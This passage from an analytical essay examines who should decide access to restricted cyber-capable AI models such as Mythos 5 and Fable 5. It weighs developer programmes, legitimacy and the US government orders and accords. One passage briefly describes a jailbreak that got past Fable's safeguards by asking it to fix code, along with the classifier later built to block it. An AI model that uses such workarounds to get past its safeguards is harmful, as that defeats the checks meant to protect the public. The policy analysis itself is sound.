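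Finished patches require less work from the recipient. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, a project in which experts check the models' findings and test fixes before sending them to open-source maintainers. By November, OpenAI's *Daybreak* listed 1,885 findings in 65 projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458 (69%). The accepted patches corresponded to at most about a quarter of the findings. These results are encouraging, but experts had filtered the patches first, and the figures don't show how many users installed them.

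Developers can also give money or credits for using their models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that find and patch flaws in open-source projects. Credits can't pay a maintainer's rent or replace a utility's obsolete equipment, so a dollar of credit may be worth much less to either than a dollar in cash.

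The most useful thing to offer the utility might be an engineer. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest placing AI engineers inside organisations that can't hire their own, and possibly creating a national service programme to train more. Some OpenAI engineers help partner companies build security products, which is valuable but helps utilities only indirectly. OpenAI has also started a trial with an American information-sharing centre to train state and local security staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026).

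A developer with few engineers can work through security firms. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a scheme in which approved firms use the company's restricted models for their customers, who receive the results but not the model. Giving fewer organizations access can also make a leak less likely. If 1,000 utilities each had a 1% chance of leaking access, a leak would be almost certain. If ten firms with the same individual chance served all of those utilities, the chance of a leak would be under 10%.

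But an attacker who took over one of those firms might reach 100 utilities. TechInformed raises this concern about OpenAI's plan. It cites a security company's report in which abuse of the remote management tools that service firms use to control customers' computers made up 26% of detections. Using intermediaries reduces the number of places where the model can leak, but it makes each intermediary a more attractive target. Developers should hold these firms to stricter standards than ordinary users and limit how many customers' systems each employee can reach.

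### When a substitute satisfies the claim

A substitute satisfies an excluded defender's safety claim when it protects the defender about as well and as soon as the model would have. A tested patch may even be better than access for the maintainer, because it saves weeks of unpaid work. The utility would probably choose an engineer over an account it can't use. A list of flaws wouldn't satisfy either of them without someone to fix the flaws.

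The timing of a free scan matters as much as its quality. A scan that begins six months after Glasswing partners received the model may find the same flaws, but attackers could have had a comparable open-weight model for part of that time. The developer should also search the systems that the defender considers most important. For a water company, that means testing the pumps, not only scanning the website.

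Some substitutes leave the defender dependent on the developer. A patch keeps working even if the developer goes out of business, but a scanning service is needed for as long as programmers keep changing the code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the $1 billion is credit against OpenAI's own products, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. The subsidy may do much good in that time, but a utility that reorganises its security work around Daybreak could then have to pay full price or start again.

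Hospitals reasonably rely on outside companies for electricity and medicines, and few could write their own operating systems. Dependence becomes a problem when the provider can withdraw something essential at short notice and the customer has no good alternative, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline. A developer can reduce the danger by promising several months' notice, letting defenders keep their findings in a format other tools can read, and funding work with rival or open-weight models. An engineer on loan should also train the utility's staff so that they keep some of the skill when the loan ends.

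The central bank's claim to access is the hardest to meet with a substitute. If an American company scanned the bank's software, it would hold a record of the weaknesses in another country's payment system and might one day have to give that record to its own government, so the bank could reasonably prefer to run the tests itself. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the records it needs for monitoring on cloud systems those organisations control. This might resolve the concern about records, but Anthropic would still control the model and could end the bank's access. A tested patch for the bank's existing flaws would be worth accepting in the meantime, but the bank would still need a way to examine new software.

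## Who has the right to decide

Even when a developer chooses its partners by sensible criteria, people can object that it had no right to make the choice. Suppose the locksmith can re-cut only fifty locks, and he picks the ones that matter most, at the hospital, the school and the pumping station. The town council would have chosen worse, because two councillors would have put their own streets first. The householders can still ask who gave the locksmith the authority to decide.

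A decision can be good, in that it has good results or the person making it has good reason to expect them, without being legitimate. A legitimate decision comes from someone with the right to make it, through a process that people have reason to accept even when they dislike the outcome. Someone who loses a court case may think the judge foolish and still accept that the judge had the right to rule. Much of the praise for Project Glasswing was about how carefully Anthropic acted, which does not answer objections to its authority.

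### The case against private choice

The argument that no private company may settle the matter alone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Choosing who gets a dangerous model first affects the basic security of people outside the company.
2. Those people can't escape the effects, and they can't vote the company's managers out.
3. Nobody may hold that kind of power over others without public authority.
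4. A private company may therefore not decide alone whose infrastructure gets protection first.

Mosk's study partly supports the first premise, because Anthropic's choice affected whose software got repaired. But nobody knows how much this changed anyone's risk of a break-in.

The second premise holds for most people. A business that dislikes Anthropic can buy from OpenAI, but a patient doesn't choose her hospital's software supplier, let alone the AI developer that gives or refuses that supplier early access. She can ask her government to press the developer, but European officials pressed Anthropic and ENISA still waited until September for Mythos 5.

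Most of the disagreement is over the third premise. Private companies routinely make decisions that affect strangers' security. Microsoft decides when to stop patching an old version of Windows, and few people think it needs a parliament's permission. Someone who accepts the argument could reply that Microsoft announces these dates years ahead and that its customers can move to another system. The defenders excluded in April had no such notice or alternative. But this reply changes the premise, because it objects to power without checks or alternatives, whoever holds it. Under the revised premise, a company could keep the decision if outsiders had a real way to challenge it. Its power would also shrink as rivals caught up, and OpenAI was offering Europe its own cyber model within five weeks of Glasswing's launch.

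### Freedom from domination

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why unchecked power can be objectionable even when the person who holds it is kind. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them, contrary to a common view. He considers a slave whose kind master never gives him an order. The slave still isn't free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked and the slave has to stay on his good side. Pettit calls this domination, which a check on the master's power would end but greater kindness would not.

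Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, turns the idea into a practical test of whether the people affected by a decision can challenge it, have it reviewed and get it overridden. Rost applied this test and five others to six arrangements for governing AI, from the rules on sentencing software to AI developers' voluntary commitments. Legitimacy and freedom from domination were under strain more consistently than the ability to correct or shut down a system. One person gave all the ratings, so the pattern is tentative. But even the simplest technology had the problem. American defendants can't inspect or contest the software that estimates their risk of reoffending, although any statistician could understand it. The cause in that case is a missing right, which Rost thinks ordinary administrative law could supply.

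A power company in Project Glasswing might be in a similar position to the slave with the kind master, though far less badly off. Even if Anthropic treats it very well and would never retaliate, the company has a reason not to criticise Anthropic in public, because it can't be certain it would keep its place when the next model arrives.

A critic can answer that refusing to help someone is not interference. A baker who won't sell me bread doesn't dominate me if there is another bakery on the street. Pettit's theory does fit a simple refusal badly, but it fits much better when one company both adds to a danger and controls the best protection against it, or can withdraw a service people depend on. The complaint is therefore most serious in the first months of a new capability, before there are substitutes.

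### Ownership, expertise and speed

Anthropic built the model and pays to run it, and owners can usually choose their customers. The law has long limited this freedom for businesses that people can't easily avoid. Many countries have required railways and telephone companies to serve everyone on reasonable terms, even though the companies owned their tracks and wires. Ownership gives a developer a strong claim to keep a dangerous model from everybody, but a weaker claim to decide alone which strangers get access when their safety depends on the decision.

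Developers also know their models better than any official does, but knowing what Mythos can do to a control system is different from knowing which pumping station a Portuguese region depends on. Medical regulation shows how to combine the two kinds of knowledge, since manufacturers supply the evidence and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides. The FDA publishes summaries of its decisions, hears advisers in public and can recall a product. Rost rates its accountability as strong. The FDA has authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, but most are narrow enough for its reviewers to assess, and a general-purpose model might be much harder to assess.

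The need for speed is the best of the three replies. If rivals are only months behind, a year of public consultation would use up the developer's whole head start. Urgency can justify acting before anyone has approved the decision, but the developer should still have to answer for it later. Anthropic could have chosen its first fifty partners in a week and submitted the list to outside reviewers in May.

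### A criterion that leads into politics

Even a developer that wants to choose well can end up making decisions that belong to governments. It might, for example, give early access where this would do most to protect democratic institutions. This sounds reasonable, since the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights already ask companies to avoid contributing to abuses and to look for ways their work might do so. A developer that helped a regime attack its own election authority would plausibly violate these principles.

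The developer first has to decide which countries count as democracies. It could rely on a published index, but experts disagree about borderline cases, and an annual index would miss a government that closed its courts last month. Two rival leaders may each claim to have won an election and ask for help defending the same ministries. Helping either would mean taking a side, and refusing both may favour whoever already controls the computers. An old ally of the developer's home country may be turning authoritarian. A powerful dictatorship may threaten a small neighbour to make it share its access.

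Even a simpler rule, such as admitting "credible defenders" first, would require someone to decide who is credible. An American company may consider the firms that run systems Americans use the most credible, while a citizen of Kenya or Chile might choose their own government's cybersecurity agency.

A public body would not necessarily handle these difficulties better. It would face the same rival leaders and the same dubious index, and an American agency would have its own reasons to favour American allies. But a public body has a better claim to make such choices, because it can be given a mandate, questioned and replaced. A developer can also avoid many of these choices by using narrower criteria, such as how many people depend on a piece of software.

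Exclusive access could also help someone seize power. Plotters usually need many accomplices, including people who can silence broadcasters or stop loyal forces from communicating. A model that could do these things would let them recruit fewer people. The more that armed forces rely on autonomous weapons, the more a successful hack could achieve. A company that controlled the only such model would also be a target for bribery, threats or infiltration.

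The worry that a company or government could use a withheld model to stage a coup remains speculative. Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network, but paralysing an army would be far harder. Releasing the model to everyone would also give it to plotters, while giving defenders early access should make a coup harder. Still, the worry is a good reason to include courts, legislatures and election authorities among those defenders, and to require more than one person's approval for the most dangerous uses. It applies to governments at least as much as to companies, since people already in office have often overthrown constitutions.

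### The White House and 70 more organisations

In late April 2026, the Trump administration told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to admit about 70 more organisations to Project Glasswing, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites an unnamed official who gave two reasons. More users would mean more chances for misuse, and the administration feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use.

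Anthropic disputed the second reason. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. The spokesperson added that the company was still talking to the government about admitting others. Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June, so the objection seems to have delayed the expansion by weeks.

The concern about misuse was reasonable, but the concern about computing power is more troubling because the National Security Agency was using Mythos. The government was helping to decide whether other customers should get a service that it wanted for itself. A hospital on the waiting list could not tell whether the White House was protecting the public or the government's own access to Mythos.

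The objection wasn't based on any public order or rule. Anthropic had reasons to go along with an informal request, because it was fighting the Pentagon in court and hoping to win back government work. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives huge power to whichever agency negotiates the contract. She was discussing the Pentagon dispute, but people outside the Mythos talks had just as little influence on them.

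### The order of 12 June

After Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. InfoQ (2026) cites reports that Amazon's security team told the White House about it. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

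At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the deadline at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

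The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had received only spoken evidence of a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. The method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws.

Anthropic made three objections. The first was that the danger was small. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do this too, even its small Haiku 4.5. The second was that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to every developer would stop almost all releases. The third was about procedure. Anthropic accepted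 that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The first objection is strong if the Amazon report was all the government had. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and officials may have known things they did not share. They also had some reason to be nervous, because Anthropic had released a Mythos-class model to the public, relying on its safeguards, and outsiders had found a gap in them within three days.

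The procedural objection doesn't depend on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Just Security pointed out that the government didn't publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The Commerce Department appears to have used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the usual proposed rule and comment period. Lawyers also doubted that export law authorised the order. Export rules cover the release of technology to foreigners, and a Harvard Law Review essay questions whether letting someone use a model releases the model itself.

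Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global. He said the government made its own assessments of frontier models through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. He also confirmed that such letters need no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it would help to know what CAISI had concluded before 12 June.

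### Eighteen days and the terms that ended them

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The public still could not use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

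Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, listed what Anthropic had agreed to do. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, gives three terms:

- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these terms or circumstances changed. Anthropic says it will also give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but stops more harmless programming requests too.

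The episode improved one safeguard and gave government testers an earlier look at new models. But "circumstances change" is such a broad condition that neither Anthropic nor a hospital that relies on its models can know what would trigger another shutdown. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". Pettit would recognise their complaint, because the government still had the power after it stopped using it.

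### The limits on GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

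OpenAI first released the model on 26 June to a small group of partners, which Quartz (2026) put at 20. Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. Publicly, OpenAI described the process in milder terms, saying that it shared names and officials gave feedback. It called the arrangement voluntary and said it didn't want this to become the "long-term default" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after receiving what it called a green light from the government. Fortune (2026) noted that Altman did not say what OpenAI had changed in the meantime.

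A 13-day delay is short, and officials may have used it well. OpenAI also avoided a sudden shutdown like the one Anthropic's customers had suffered. But the request came less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic, so OpenAI had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing. The public should judge a request as an order if the company can't safely refuse it.

Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who says that the country has had an "informal" licensing system for AI, without consistent rules, since Mythos. Other critics fear that a system with no published criteria or appeals would let officials decide which companies may compete.

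### The same tests for company and state

The same five tests can apply to companies and governments. People should be able to read the rules before a decision, learn the reasons after it, and appeal it. Similar cases should get similar treatment, and someone independent should review the decision.

| Test | Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners, April | Commerce Department order, June | Limits on GPT-5.6, June |
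|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Only a general aim of protecting critical software | None on when a model needs a licence | None |
| Reasons given | For withholding the model, but not for each choice of partner | National security, without details | Security concerns, in general terms |
| Chance to appeal | None described | Anthropic could negotiate, but its customers could not | OpenAI could negotiate, but there was no known route for customers |
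| Equal treatment | Mostly large American firms, with no open application | One developer's models, and all foreign nationals whatever their purpose | One developer's model, with customers cleared individually |
| Independent review | None described | Other departments did not have to approve | None described |

All three decisions did badly. Anthropic gave the fullest reasons, since it had published hundreds of pages on why it was withholding the model. It has since improved on rules too, and its Cyber Verification Program now states who can apply for each tier. The government has been slower. A presidential order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give officials a new model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The framework was still confidential on 9 September, when about 30 groups from across the political spectrum asked the president to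 publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay secret, but argues that the standards and structure should not. The groups also worried that a framework known only to the largest developers would disadvantage smaller ones.

Officials have a better claim to hold this power than Anthropic does, because voters elected the president, Congress passed the export laws, and nobody elected Anthropic. A defender of the government could call this the most important difference, and the table leaves it out. But officials still have to use the power fairly, and courts and elections can hold them to account only if people know what they decided and why. The June order was also aimed at people in Germany and Japan, who have no vote for the president. By the argument against private choice, they can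 object to the U.S. government holding this power for nearly the same reason they can object to Anthropic holding it.

Secret evidence and real emergencies justify giving a government some leeway. A government that learns of an attack in progress can't wait for public comments, but it can publish a summary of its reasons within a few weeks and let a judge with security clearance see the rest.

### Four ways to move the decision

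Reformers can try to constrain the developer or give the decision to someone else. The times in this table are rough guesses.

| Remedy | Who would decide | How soon it could start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | The developer | Weeks | The developer can rewrite the criteria and judges its own compliance |
| Outside access board | Members from several fields and countries | Months | Someone has to appoint and pay the members |
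| Statute | A public agency, with appeals to a court | A year or more | It covers one country and may date quickly |
| International arrangement | Several governments together | Years | Important countries may not join |

Published criteria would help even if a company wrote them. After the June order, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others started drafting a common way to score jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed four measures: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. It might score high on the third or fourth, since it needed little more than a request to fix some code. Anthropic did not specify what total score should take a model offline, but a shared scale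 would have let the company and the Commerce Department say exactly where they disagreed. A scale drafted by developers could be too lenient towards them, so outsiders should be able to change it.

An outside board, similar to the independent body that Anthropic suggested in April, could hear appeals and approve the criteria. Its members could include security engineers, people who run hospitals and water systems, and representatives from countries without a leading AI developer. The developer could still admit someone at once in an emergency, and the board could confirm or reverse that decision within a month. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, is a partial precedent. Meta has to follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its broader advice. An access board with the same limits could correct an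 unfair refusal, but it could not force a developer to widen a programme that was too small.

Only a law can bind the government as well as the companies. It could require written reasons for each restriction, a date on which the restriction lapses unless officials renew it, and a right of appeal. It could also give an expert body such as the UK's AI Security Institute automatic access to the most capable models. That body could refer a model to a regulator, who could delay its public release until defences had caught up. The disclosure laws in California, New York and the EU require reports on models but let developers decide which defenders get access to the models. A new statute would need a way to change its technical thresholds quickly, since a capability that only one model has can become freely downloadable within months.

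An international arrangement is the only one of the four that would give a foreign hospital's government a real part in the decision. It could also prevent the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. A strong treaty looks unlikely. Ahead of their December summit, all the G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed non-binding principles against creating new AI regulators. A smaller agreement might be more practical. The United States and its allies could promise that their cybersecurity agencies will all receive restricted models at the same time and under the same security rules. Such an agreement would have given ENISA access in the spring, if it had a secure system ready, but poorer countries outside the alliance would gain nothing.

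These remedies suit different decisions. Developers choose partners every few months, so published criteria with appeals to an outside board are the most realistic check on those choices. Shutting down a model that millions of people use is rarer and more drastic, so the power to do it should come from a statute.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

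The accord creates no new legal requirements, although it acknowledges that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord originally had no deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees should aim to meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

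The four layers and the new deadlines don't cover who should get a restricted model, when a developer should withhold one, or how long a head start should last. They also don't require a company to tell the public about an unreleased model. Extracts in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) show that the auditors report to the company's own board committee.

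The accord could still help people outside the companies. Its controls apply during training, so they cover models that developers never release. An auditor might also catch the kind of failure that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the auditor's brief were widened, it could check a sample of accepted and refused access applications against the developer's published criteria and publicly report whether the developer followed them.
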